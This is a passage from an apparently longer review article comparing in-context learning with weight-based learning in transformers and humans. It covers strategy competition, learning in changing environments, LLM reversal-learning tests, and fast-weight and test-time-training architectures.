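*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) traces research on how training data affect in-context learning to Chan and colleagues (2022), who trained transformers to label handwritten characters. In-context learning appeared when the data were "bursty", meaning that the character to be labelled also tended to appear in the context, and when there were many classes of characters with varied examples of each. With other data, the networks memorised the labels quickly and never learned to use the context. In 2023, Singh and another group of colleagues reported that in-context learning could appear and then vanish if training went on long enough. The weights were changing throughout, and further training replaced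 in-context learning with another strategy.

The 2025 study reproduced this in a transformer with two layers. Each sequence contained two labelled characters and a third for the network to label. The third belonged to the same class as one of the first two, so the network could copy its label from the context. It could also memorise the labels, because each of the 12,800 classes kept the same label throughout training. The network copied at first. The two strategies coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million sequences, and after that the network used the memorised labels even when the context contradicted them.

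The network had memorised which label belonged to which class, but could use this knowledge only to choose among the labels in the context. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning. When the correct label was missing from the context, the network scored barely above chance. When the correct label was there but attached to the wrong character, the network chose it 98.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between the two labels.

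A network with this hybrid would fail the first two of the three tests, so an experimenter who used only those two might conclude that it had learned nothing. People trained with a skew of 4 could answer correctly even when the correct digit was not on the ring. The digits around the ring were random in their memory test, so the correct one was missing on about 48% of trials (0.9⁷), and they still scored 97.4%.

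Both strategies in the network used the same second layer, which finds a label in the context and copies it to the output. Only the first layer's function changed. At first it attached each label to the character before it, and later it processed each label on its own. The strategies therefore compete for the first layer, but both help build the second.

To test the cooperation, the team trained new networks on data with no fixed labels, so that only copying from the context could work. Learning stalled for a long time, but a network given the trained second layer of a hybrid-strategy network quickly learned to copy. In-context learning thus developed more easily when memorising was also possible.

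Singh and colleagues condensed these dynamics into a small mathematical model. With single numbers in place of their vectors, the error is

L = [(1 − abc)² + m] (1 − dbc)² + k a²d².

Here b and c are the shared parts, a is needed only for copying from the context, and d is needed only for the hybrid. The error falls if either product, abc or dbc, approaches 1. The constant m is the error that remains when the network relies on copying alone, and the last term penalises having a and d at once. Suppose b and c have reached 1 and m and k are both 0.1, as in the team's simulation.

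| Strategy in place | a | d | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Copying from the context | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Hybrid | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

In the simulation, *d* is a vector of 160 numbers and the others have 20 each, so *d* takes longer to learn. Copying develops first and removes most of the error. The hybrid then slowly removes the rest and drives *a* back to zero. If *m* is 0, copying already brings the error to zero, so training does not move the network away from it.

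The team used the model to work out how to make in-context learning last. Copying had been slightly less accurate because the network had to match two different drawings of the same character. When the team made the drawing in the context identical to the one the network was asked about, in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer, although fading is so slow at that size that the comparison network had not completely lost it either.

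Singh and colleagues also found that once the hybrid had fully formed, further training on data that allowed either strategy did not bring in-context learning back. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield compare this with the people who began with repetition and then had trouble finding the rule. The comparison is loose, because their own transformers switched strategies in both directions. In the experiment on pictures, the transformers had to abandon the old strategy because it stopped working when the data changed, whereas in the experiment on characters it still gave the right answers. The people who began with repetition also needed the rule once the diverse half began, but they had only 60 trials in which to find it.

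### Errors link the two kinds of learning

The two kinds of learning interact partly by competing for the same circuits. *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) proposes that in-context learning also reduces weight change. If a network already gets the answer right from its context, there is little error, so gradient descent hardly changes its weights.

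A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Let a network's answer be c + w, where c is what it infers from the context and w is what its weights have stored. The correct answer is 1, and after each trial the weight changes by

w ← w + 0.1(1 − c − w).

After 20 trials, the weight w reaches 0.88 if the context contributes nothing, but only 0.09 if the context contributes 0.9. The network that gets 0.9 from the context does better during training, starting from the first trial, but if the context is removed, it has only the 0.09 stored in w.

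Russin, Pavlick and Frank tested this idea on learning tasks from earlier studies of people. In one, each of 25 coloured animals had a place on a five-by-five grid. The colour determined the column and the animal determined the row, or the other way round. People learned the places of nine animals and then had to work out the other 16. Someone who knows the column for blue and the row for alligators can place a blue alligator without having seen one. 47 of the 58 people who saw all the examples of one colour together, and all those of one animal together, generalised in this way, compared with 36 of the 60 who saw the same kinds of examples in mixed order.

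A transformer trained on this task from random weights learned the nine examples but failed on the new combinations. It learned better when the examples were mixed than when they came in blocks, because training on one block damaged what it had learned from the previous one. The team then trained transformers on 12,000 tasks of the same type, each with a differently arranged grid. With frozen weights, these networks correctly placed nearly all the new combinations in an unfamiliar grid, and they did better when the examples came in blocks.

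The team next rotated the grid by 45 degrees, so that changing either the colour or the animal changed both coordinates. The networks could no longer infer a simple rule from the context and made many errors. When the team let their weights change, the errors caused large updates, and mixed examples again worked better than blocks. The same networks had learned better from blocks when they could infer the rule.

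People show a similar reversal in a different task, sorting lines into two categories. In an earlier study, blocking helped by 0.47 standard deviations when one feature, such as length, decided the category, and mixing helped by 0.33 standard deviations when length and angle decided it together. The transformers reproduced this pattern too. Nobody has yet tested people on the rotated grid, where the account predicts that mixing would help them.

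Part of the match comes from how the team trained the networks. Every one of the 12,000 practice tasks had a simple rule and came in blocks, and the team confirmed that the advantage of blocks depended on this. Two large language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, give somewhat more independent evidence, because their developers had not trained them for this task. Given the nine examples as text, they also generalised to new combinations, did better with blocks and did poorly on the rotated grid. Nobody knows, though, which features of ordinary text made them do better with blocks.

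The link through errors also predicts a trade-off between flexibility and retention, which the team tested by randomly blocking the networks' attention to the examples in their context. The manuscript version, *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2025), reports that blocking more attention made the networks generalise worse at first and make more errors while learning. It also made them remember the examples better when they later had to answer without any context.

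In the human experiments that inspired this test, people learned which response went with each of several pictures. With few pictures to keep in mind, they learned within a few presentations, and scalp electrodes picked up weaker signals of reward prediction error. With more pictures, they learned more slowly but remembered better afterwards. In Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025), Frank says this is because errors prompt the brain to update long-term memory. Faster learning also went with faster forgetting in Lee and colleagues' mice.

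### When reasoning competes with memory

The tests so far measure only accuracy. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for more detailed evidence of each strategy in problems about order. For example, if Leo is taller than Max and Max is taller than Owen, then Leo is taller than Owen. A learner can memorise everybody's position in the ranking and compare two positions directly, or go through the statements in the context one at a time.

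These methods should lead to opposite patterns of mistakes. If each memorised position has random noise with a standard deviation of one rank, the learner orders neighbours correctly 76% of the time and people three ranks apart 98% of the time. A learner who reasons through the statements needs only one to compare neighbours, but three to link people three ranks apart. If this learner handles each statement correctly 90% of the time and guesses after any slip, accuracy is 95% for neighbours and 86% for people three ranks apart.

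Forty people learned the order of seven pictures and then took both kinds of test. When they answered from memory, they did better on pictures that were further apart in the order. When they used statements about new pictures, they did worse and took longer as the distance grew. Fifteen of 18 language models showed the same contrast. They did better on pairs that were further apart in the ranking when asked about familiar facts, such as which of two countries has more people, but worse on such pairs when given made-up statements about people's heights.

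In a second experiment, 99 people read statements about which of two animals was heavier and answered according to them. Accuracy rose with distance when the statements matched the real world, but fell with distance when the order was shuffled. In the shuffled case, people made the most mistakes when the correct answer contradicted what they knew about the animals.

Language models had the same difficulty when they answered immediately. In 81 of 110 model-topic combinations, they did better with true statements than with reversed ones. Writing out their reasoning first improved their answers to the reversed statements in 98 of the 110. The result of a conflict trial therefore depends on how long the learner has to think as well as on earlier training. A person who answers quickly from memory might follow the context if given a few more seconds.

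The team also erased the part of the internal activity that encoded an item's familiar rank, both in small transformers and in Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. Answers from memory got worse, while answers given after reasoning stayed largely intact. Disabling a few of the attention heads that read the statements had the opposite effect. These interventions provide stronger evidence for two mechanisms than behaviour alone.

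Training diversity mattered here too, but the boundary was at a different skew, so a skew of 1 is not a universal threshold. Russin, Kim and colleagues trained transformers on 100 orderings of the same items, each with its own cue, and varied how often each ordering came up. With skews between 2 and 4, the same networks did well on both tests, whereas almost all the transformers in the picture task had specialised. The networks were larger, the task was different and most training examples included written reasoning, so it is unclear which of these differences explains the result.

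Contradiction between the things to be learned also mattered more than their number. The team gave networks between one and ten orderings, which either rearranged the same items or used separate ones. Memory suffered more when the orderings rearranged the same items and so contradicted each other. A reversal task is an extreme case, because memorising which option is better helps only until the next reversal.

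How much context a model sees during training may also matter, but *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) describes this question as largely unstudied. Outside researchers cannot rerun the training of a large language model with more or less repetition, so the evidence that diversity and repetition cause the switch comes mainly from small transformers, many with only two layers. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield found the same trade-off in models with up to ten layers, but these are still far smaller than commercial models.

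### What the tests measure in people

A transformer that passes the context test with frozen weights must be adapting through its activity. The tests on people record only their answers, and none of these studies directly measured or blocked synaptic change.

The people who learned the "+3 steps" rule discovered it over dozens of trials with feedback and still knew it in the tests. Changes in their synapses may well have stored it, which would match a transformer, whose weights also contain the procedure for using the context. But the information that the rule applies to was on the screen throughout each trial. People had to find a picture and count three steps, but they didn't have to remember what had happened on recent trials. A monkey in a reversal task has to remember which choices were rewarded, so the picture task provides little evidence about whether neural activity can hold that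 kind of memory.

The memory test is just as ambiguous, because it came soon after training and, with a skew of 4, a person needed to know little more than one digit. They could keep that in mind by repeating it silently, and this activity-based memory would count as "in weights" on this test. Testing people again the next day would help, since a digit held only in ongoing activity should be gone by then.

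The people and the transformers also differed in how much experience they had. The transformers started from random weights and trained on hundreds of thousands of sequences, whereas the people had 150 trials and a lifetime of solving puzzles. The transformers had to learn how to look things up, but the people surely knew how already, and their training may only have determined whether they thought of doing it. That could explain why early diversity helped the people and not the transformers, since someone who has noticed a rule can memorise a few digits without losing it.

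A drug experiment comes closer to testing the mechanism. Russin, Kim and colleagues describe a 2006 study in which people learned an ordering after taking midazolam, which temporarily impairs explicit memory but spares more automatic kinds of learning. These people later did better than a comparison group on pairs they had not seen. Russin, Kim and colleagues also trained a transformer on an ordering with the attention heads that read the context disabled. It later did better on new pairs from memory, but worse at using the context. Both results suggest that relying on explicit reasoning during learning can reduce what the slower system stores. But the human study had only 11 people per drug, with a p-value of 0.03, and because midazolam acts on the whole brain, the study cannot identify which synapses stored the ordering.

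## Which route works better as the environment changes faster or less predictably?

In Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's picture task, the correct digit was always three steps from the matching picture, so what people learned about the rule stayed true. In a changing environment, old evidence can become wrong, and both in-context learning and weight change then face a trade-off. A learner that relies on only its last few experiences is easily misled by chance, but relying on many means learning partly from conditions that no longer hold.

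### How much of the past to use

Suppose a learner wants to know the current value of a quantity that drifts at random. Each observation is the value at that moment plus noise with variance σ². Between observations, the value takes a random step with variance q. If the learner averages its last n observations, its expected squared error is

σ²/n + q(n − 1)(2n − 1)/(6n).

The first term is noise, which shrinks as n grows, and the second is staleness. The latest random step is missing from n − 1 of the n observations, the step before it from n − 2, and so on, so the staleness is q[(n − 1)² + (n − 2)² + … + 1²]/n², which simplifies to the second term.

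A value learner does not keep a window of observations. It updates one estimate by a fraction a of each error, and its own error settles at

aσ²/(2 − a) + (1 − a)²q/(a(2 − a)).

The table uses σ² = 1 and q = 0.01.

| Learner | Noise | Staleness | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the last 5 | 0.200 | 0.012 | 0.212 |
| Average of the last 17 | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.111 |
| Average of the last 100 | 0.010 | 0.328 | 0.338 |
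| Learning rate 0.3 | 0.176 | 0.010 | 0.186 |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.095 |
| Learning rate 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.243 | 0.253 |

A long window and a low learning rate fail in the same way. The best window is roughly √(3σ²/q), which is 17 here. It would fall to 2 if q were a hundred times larger and rise to 173 if q were a hundred times smaller. The best window is also longer when observations are noisier.

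A transformer whose attention falls by 10% per trial computes the same estimate as a value learner with a learning rate of 0.1, so it would also have an error of 0.095. Neither route therefore has a built-in advantage under steady drift, and accuracy depends on whether the learner forgets at the right speed.

The routes do differ in how easily a learner can change that speed. A transformer with a hundred outcomes in its context can average the last five when that is useful, provided that training has taught it to do so, whereas a synapse that has combined the hundred into one number cannot recover the last five.

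### Attention that forgets

Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, analysed this trade-off inside an attention layer. Each prompt contained examples of a linear rule, y = w · x, whose ten weights changed from one example to the next according to

wᵢ = γwᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ,

where γ is at most 1 and eᵢ is random noise. These are weights of the rule in the environment, and the network's own weights stay fixed after training. The layer used linear attention, a simplified form that keeps a running sum of the examples. In the gated version, the layer multiplies this sum by a forgetting factor λ before adding each example. With λ = 1 it never forgets.

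Qin and colleagues proved that training a single layer converges to the best solution for its λ, and they derived the remaining error. Under simplifying approximations, the error is lowest at some λ below 1. In the two special cases they worked out, the best λ is close to γ, so the layer should forget at roughly the same rate as the rule does. In experiments with 100 examples per prompt, λ also had to suit the rate of change.

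Adaptive filters, which track a changing signal by updating their parameters, also have a best step size or forgetting factor, as engineers have long known. Qin and colleagues' layer had lower errors than two standard filters. But the filters used one fixed setting at every rate of change, and the layer had trained on ten million prompts of the same kind. The comparison shows the value of that training more than a general advantage of context over weight change.

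The filters' results also show that when a rule changes fast enough, older examples are almost useless to either route. At γ = 0.975, the filters' errors were 1.48 and 1.29. Always guessing zero would give an error of about 2.03 if the inputs have unit variance, so the filters had learned something useful. At γ = 0.8, where the rule changes faster, their errors were 0.26, and guessing zero would give 0.28.

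The team also put both kinds of attention into GPT-2, a small language model, and had it label sentences as positive or negative. The gated version did best, with λ = 0.9. This is weak evidence about how well either version tracks a changing environment, because the labelling rule stays the same throughout such a prompt.

### How people adjust

People's learning rates rise in volatile periods. Noise and change both produce surprises, but a learner should average over more trials when the surprises come from noise and over fewer when they come from change. A learner that mistakes one for the other therefore moves its learning rate in the wrong direction.

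In *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025), 37 people did a reversal task in which one option paid 75% of the time and the other 25%. They chose the better option on 71.6% of trials, close to the rate for a near-optimal strategy. The strategy did better than people on the last two trials before a reversal but worse on the second trial after one. A learning rate slightly above the ideal would produce this pattern, because it makes choices less reliable while the odds are stable and speeds up recovery after they change. A tendency to expect reversals would also produce it.

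People can also skip gradual relearning. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave people and language models four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "teq", each with the correct answer "left" or "right". From time to time, all four correct answers flipped without warning. A learner that has worked out that the answers flip together can make one error and then answer the other three words correctly, while one that treats each word separately has to make an error on each.

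In the human sessions that showed this kind of inference, accuracy was near zero on the first trial after a flip and above 90% on the second, which used a different word. The team selected these sessions by accuracy on the second trial, which partly explains the high score. The result still shows that some people generalised from a single error, which they could not have done by learning each word separately, however fast they learned.

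### Jumps, returning rules and new rules

A window of 17 is best for steady drift. If the quantity instead stays constant and then jumps by 2, with the same noise as before, an average of the last 17 observations still includes twelve old ones after five new observations, and its expected squared error is 2.05. A learner that has noticed the jump and averages only the five new observations has an expected squared error of 0.20. Sudden change therefore favours a learner that can infer that a change has happened, as in the earlier example, where inference needed three missing rewards and slow value learning needed fourteen.

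Fast forgetting hurts a learner when old rules return. If attention to past outcomes falls by 10% per trial, an outcome from 50 trials ago has 0.5% of the influence of the latest one, so the learner would have to relearn each rule when it came back. It does better to store each rule and use recent outcomes only to work out which one applies. A long context could hold the rules if the old trials are still in it. Over days or months, the weights are more likely to hold them, because someone will have cleared the AI's context or the brain's activity will have faded.

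Inference works worst when the rule is wholly new. A rat that considers only "follow the light" and "press left" cannot arrive at "alternate sides", however much evidence it collects. Similarly, a network with fixed weights is limited to rules it can build from what it learned in training. Its weights have to change for it to learn a rule outside that range. If the rule is within range but the learner will need it after the context is gone, the rule has to be stored in the weights or in some other lasting memory.

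Unpredictability can therefore favour either route. If the learner knows the possible rules but not when they will change, inference from context works well. If the learner cannot foresee the next rule, it is more likely to need lasting change, which usually takes more experience.

### When old knowledge becomes a cost

How long a rule lasts also matters, because the benefit of learning it properly takes time to outweigh the early errors. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training a network on a series of tasks. A retaining learner trains on all the data so far, while a fresh learner resets its weights whenever the task changes and trains only on the current one. The fresh learner makes more errors at first, but it may end up with a better solution because that solution doesn't also have to fit the old tasks.

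If the retaining learner's final error is higher by I, and the fresh learner accumulates D more error while it is still learning, the two break even at a task duration of

N = D/I.

Suppose starting afresh adds 240 units of error in total and the compromise adds 0.08 per step. Old knowledge then helps on tasks shorter than 3,000 steps and hurts on longer ones. This assumes that tasks are equally long, both learners get the same computation per step and approach a stable solution, and only performance on the current task counts. If I is zero or negative, there is no such limit.

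The team tested the idea on photographs that changed gradually between 2004 and 2014, on five unrelated classification data sets in sequence, and on ten robot-arm tasks. The table gives average accuracy for the first two tests and the success rate for the robot tasks.

| Benchmark | Fresh learner | Retaining learner |
|---|---|---|
| Gradually changing photographs | 46.5% | 68.1% |
| Five unrelated data sets | 47.0% | 43.0% |
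| Robot-arm tasks | 51.4% | 27.4% |

For the photographs, making each task four times as long raised the scores to 64.1% and 73.2%, so old data helped less but still helped. For the other two benchmarks, old data already hurt at the shortest duration tested. These results fit the theory, but no single benchmark showed old data switching from helpful to harmful as tasks got longer.

Short tasks favour retention here, whereas fast drift called for a short window earlier. The two results are compatible because they concern different things. A task's duration determines how much time the learner has to start again, and the size of the change determines how misleading the old data are. In Lanzillota and colleagues' mathematical model, the best amount of memory depends on how the tasks move over time:

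- If they stay within a fixed range, the learner should keep everything.
- If they move steadily in one direction, it should train only on the current task.
- If they wander at random, it should keep a limited number of recent tasks.

In one simulation of random wandering, the best memory covered 173 tasks when each lasted one step, 17 when each lasted ten, and 2 when each lasted a hundred. Each of these is 170 to 200 steps of experience. When tasks lasted 1,000 steps, training on the current task alone worked best.

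Both of these learners change their weights, but the same arithmetic can compare weight change with adapting from context. Suppose a model adapts from its context almost at once but continues to make 0.02 more units of error per trial than a model retrained on the new rule, and retraining adds 40 units of error at the start. Retraining then reduces total error only if the rule lasts more than 2,000 trials. A mouse whose rewards change every 60 to 80 trials is far below such a threshold, and a company whose product names change once a decade is probably above it. If the context-based model has no lasting disadvantage, retraining never reduces total error.

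### Slow weights under gradual change

Liu and Mou's results suggested that benchmarks with abrupt changes exaggerate the loss of plasticity, and so perhaps the value of resetting a network. Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, tested agents in two environments that changed gradually. In one, an agent moved through four rooms on a slippery floor, where the chance that a slip would replace its chosen action with another rose and fell in a noisy wave. In the other, simulated bodies learned to walk or run while their mass changed every ten episodes.

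Methods that protect old weights did better than methods that reset part of the network, such as continual backpropagation. The best results came from combining successor features with weights that change at several speeds. Successor features are predictions of what an agent will encounter if it takes an action, and multiplying them by the reward attached to each feature gives the value of the action. Chua and colleagues stored these predictions in a chain of copies of the weights. Each copy pulls its neighbours towards itself, and later copies change more slowly.

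Two copies are enough to show the effect. Suppose that on each step the fast copy moves 10% of the way toward the slow one, and the slow copy moves 1% of the way toward the fast one. Both start at 0, and new experience then holds the fast copy at 1. If this lasts 20 steps, the slow copy reaches 0.18, and both settle at about 0.26 after the experience ends. If it lasts 200 steps, both settle at about 0.88. The system therefore keeps most of a long change but mostly undoes a brief one once it ends.

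Agents with six or nine copies learned better than those with three. Storing ordinary action values in this way worked best when the changes in mass were a quarter of the largest the simulation could handle, but successor features worked better when the changes were larger. The competing networks still performed worse when they were made bigger.

Every kind of drift in these experiments kept the slipperiness or the mass within a range, and most repeatedly brought back earlier conditions. Lanzillota and colleagues also recommend, on theoretical grounds, keeping old knowledge in this case. The results might not hold for a robot whose joints wear out, since its old condition never returns. The experimenters also judged adaptation by learning performance, without measuring plasticity directly, and ran each method only five times.

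### When old context misleads

An agent with fixed weights doesn't have to protect them from new learning, but its context can become outdated. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that learn from rewards in their context. It defines the value of an item in the context as the difference that item makes to the agent's current decisions. A successful episode from last week has negative value if the agent copies it after the rewards have changed. The same episode can become useful again if the old rewards return.

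Old context can outweigh new evidence in a simple average. Suppose an option was rewarded on 80% of 100 trials, then the environment changed and it was rewarded on only 20% of the next ten. The average over all 110 trials is 0.75, so the option still looks good. With 1,000 old trials, the average is 0.79. If attention to a trial falls by 10% with each later trial, the estimate is 0.41 in both cases. A longer context therefore helps only if the model can discount the part that no longer applies.

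Run and Ding call this problem context inertia and describe several others. An agent that searches a large memory may retrieve an episode because it resembles the current situation, even though the rewards were different then. An agent that summarises its history to save space may drop the one surprising outcome that revealed the change. If someone remaps the controls, the agent may choose the right plan but carry out the wrong action. Deleting old material reduces some of these risks but leaves the agent unprepared when an old rule returns.

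Many evaluations miss these failures because they test a model on a new task that then stays the same, or clear the context when the task changes. A better test would keep the evidence after the change constant and vary how much old evidence comes before it. If performance falls as the old evidence grows, the model is relying on outdated context. Run and Ding also recommend testing both a case where the agent should discard old context and a case where it should recover that context, since an agent that always favours recent evidence would pass only the first.

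### Language models when the rewards change

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language models detect changes but often keep making the old choice for too long. The most detailed test is in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, April 2026). Each model chose between two planets 250 times in each of 200 runs. The planets gave rewards 80% and 20% of the time, 20% and 80%, or 50% each. The researchers told the models in the prompt that the better planet might change several times, and listed every earlier choice and outcome.

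The table gives results for the version in which the next set of chances was random. The human data are included for reference and do not come from a matched control group.

| | Switched after a loss | Trials on the old option after a reversal | Wins in 250 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.8% | 27.4 | 117.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 10.9 | 131.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 21.0% | 10.1 | 136.1 |
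| People | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137.4 |

Guessing would win 125 times on average, so DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than chance. Gemini-3-Flash won almost as often as people even though it took over three times as long to leave the old option, so total reward can hide slow adaptation. Rarely switching after a single loss can be reasonable, because even the better planet loses 20% of the time, but staying for ten trials is harder to justify. DeepSeek's 27 trials somewhat overstate its delay, because the chances of winning stayed the same for at most 16 trials and the count must have continued past later changes.

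The team also fitted a value-learning model to the choices, which gave learning rates after losses of 0.03 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.11 for GPT-5.2, 0.26 for Gemini-3-Flash and 0.76 for people. These rates only summarise behaviour, because the language models' weights were fixed and people may have been inferring the reversals.

A sentence in the prompt can make the problem worse. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, tested four models current in January 2026. The models repeatedly chose which of two opponents to play at rock–paper–scissors. One opponent gave them a 70% chance of winning for the first 40 trials, and then the opponents swapped odds. In some runs, the prompt said the initially easier opponent was "not very good at this game".

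With that sentence, all four models responded less to the swap. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were almost completely rigid, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash remained more flexible. Letting the models reason at length made only a limited difference. The sentence was accurate at the start, so the models were clearly relying on stale context. People who have been given a rule are similarly insensitive to change.

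Earlier tests had mixed results. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used a card-sorting task in which the sorting rule changed without notice after a set number of correct matches. Two of the models tested, one from Google and one from OpenAI, sorted the cards accurately and consistently. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. After a single reversal of rewards, Centaur shifted its choices only weakly on average, and in some runs it kept choosing the option that was no longer rewarded. Its training data included a similar task with several reversals.

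All these tests used sudden changes, so they provide little evidence about how language models adapt to gradual drift. Stronger models released since then may also adapt faster.

The nonsense-word task offers the best evidence on what would help. In June 2026, Zeng and Wang reported that open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families generalised from one error in only 16.2% of sessions. Larger models did so more often, as did commercial ones such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the commercial results come from only 27 sessions. After the open models were fine-tuned on sequences from the same kind of task, with different words and orders, they generalised from one error in 76.1% of sessions, and their accuracy on the first new word after an error rose from 45% to 77%. The open models therefore needed a weight change before they could reliably adapt to a flip from context alone.

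## Is there a sharp line between activity and weights?

The weights of Zeng and Wang's language models clearly changed during fine-tuning and stayed fixed during later testing. In some networks the distinction is harder to make, because a single computation can be described as a change in either weights or activity.

In a standard transformer, the attention that a stored item gets depends exponentially on how well its key k fits the query q. Linear attention leaves out the exponential. Each stored value v counts in proportion to the dot product k · q, so the output is

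y = v₁(k₁ · q) + v₂(k₂ · q) + …

The query appears in every term, so it can move outside the sum:

y = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …) q = Wq.

Here vkᵀ is a grid of numbers, each an entry of v times an entry of k. The network can therefore keep a single matrix W, add vkᵀ to it for each new item and throw the item away. Suppose "dax" has the key (1, 0) and the value 3, and "wug" has the key (0, 1) and the value 5. Then W is (3, 5), and the query (1, 0) gives 3. A search through the stored list gives 3 × 1 + 5 × 0, which is also 3.

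Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, pointed out that researchers had built such networks in the early 1990s under another name. In those systems, a slow network trained by gradient descent computes changes to the weights of a fast network as each input arrives. The matrix W is the fast network. It turns an input q into an output y, as any layer of weights does, and each change to it is a product of two activity patterns, much as in Hebbian plasticity. The running sum in the attention layer that Qin and colleagues analysed is another such matrix, so their forgetting factor is also a rate of weight decay.

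The equivalence doesn't extend to standard attention, which has to store every key. This uses more memory but makes recall more precise. If keys and values have 128 entries each, a list of 1,000 items takes up 256,000 numbers, while the matrix always takes up 16,384. But the matrix can store at most 128 items without interference, because only 128 keys can be at right angles to one another. In the small example, two items already fill the memory. Adding a third with the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 8 changes W to (7.8, 11.4), and the query for "dax" now returns 7.8 instead of 3.

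### When the rule changes

Adding up items is a poor way to follow a changing environment. Suppose a key of length 1 is first paired with the value 1 and then, after the rule changes, with −1. The two additions cancel, and the key reads out as 0. Schlag and colleagues replaced the addition with an error-correcting update, the delta rule:

W ← W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ.

The network first reads out its current value for the key, Wk, and then writes a fraction β of the difference between the new value and Wk. With β = 1, the new value completely replaces the old one. The table shows how the read-out changes over one pairing of the key with 1 and two with −1.

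| Update | After 1 | After −1 | After −1 again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Addition, with 10% decay before each new item | 1 | −0.1 | −1.09 |
| Error-correcting, β = 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.63 |
| Error-correcting, β = 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Simple addition adapts more slowly the longer the old rule has lasted. After ten pairings with 1, the read-out is 10, and it takes ten pairings with −1 just to return it to 0, whereas the error-correcting update at full rate learns the new value in one pairing.

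For a key of length 1, the delta rule changes the read-out exactly as a value learner changes its estimate, with β as the learning rate. The slow network can also set a new β for every item, so training can teach it to write strongly after some events and weakly after others.

Commercial developers now use such layers. *SpectralShift* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, Nemotron-H and MiniMax-01 among the models that combine some form of linear attention with standard attention. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, explain why the combination is useful. Standard transformers are still far better at precise retrieval, but networks with the delta rule can track a changing state, such as whether the number of 1s in the input so far is odd or even, which is hard for standard transformers.

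### Networks that train while they read

The delta rule is also a step of gradient descent. The squared error ½|Wk − v|² measures how badly the matrix predicts the value from the key, and moving W against the gradient of this error gives the update above. Test-time training replaces the matrix with a small neural network, which takes gradient steps as the model reads. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) describes the fast weights as a memory of the current sequence, while the slow weights, which stay fixed during use, determine how to update the fast ones and what to do with their output.

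A computer can process many tokens in parallel when the memory is a matrix, but when it is a network of several layers, each gradient depends on the weights left by the previous step, so the exact calculation has to go token by token. In *ParaTTT*, Loo, Tumma and colleagues (2026) avoided this by guessing all the gradients at once and refining the guess twice. Their models with 340 million parameters trained 4.9 times as fast as an earlier design, but only about a third as fast as models with linear memories. The table gives results for models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and the other two columns are percentages.

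| Model | Perplexity (LAMBADA) | Finding facts in web pages (SWDE) | Finding a planted fact in 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaTTT | 9.00 | 62.8 | 53.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet (delta rule with decay) | 10.56 | 59.0 | 50.8 |
| Mamba-2 (addition with decay) | 11.62 | 56.7 | 33.4 |
| Standard transformer | 10.91 | 75.3 | 78.1 |

A memory that trains itself beat the simpler fast-weight memories here, but it recalled details less well than a full record of the context did. The team trained each version of ParaTTT only once and did not match the models' computation or memory size, so the small differences may not be reliable.

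*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) treats reading a long text as a continual-learning problem. The model attends only to the latest 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes a gradient step on its next-token predictions, which changes ordinary layers in the last quarter of the network's blocks. The team had trained the starting weights to work well after such steps. To protect what the model had already learned, they gave each of these blocks a second layer that stays fixed during reading, similar to the frozen modules engineers use against catastrophic forgetting.

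They compared it with six other designs, all with 3 billion parameters. At 128,000 tokens, it predicted text better than a transformer with full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast. But when they hid a pass key in a text of that length, the model found it only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. The 8,000-token window covers about 6% of that text, and at shorter lengths the success rate also closely matched the window's share of the text. The gradient steps therefore seem to have stored information that helps predict the rest of a book, but almost nothing about an arbitrary pass key.

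Developers can also add fast weights to an existing model. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) did this with four open models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, after some further training on long documents. The program adjusts certain weights to fit the prompt before each answer, then restores the originals afterwards. On a set of long-context tests, the average score rose by 2.9 to 4.1 points. For the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it rose from 55.8 to 59.7, while the same further training without fast weights lowered it to 49.9. On questions about real documents, this model got 31.2% right instead of 25.6%, a difference of only 12 correct answers out of 215.

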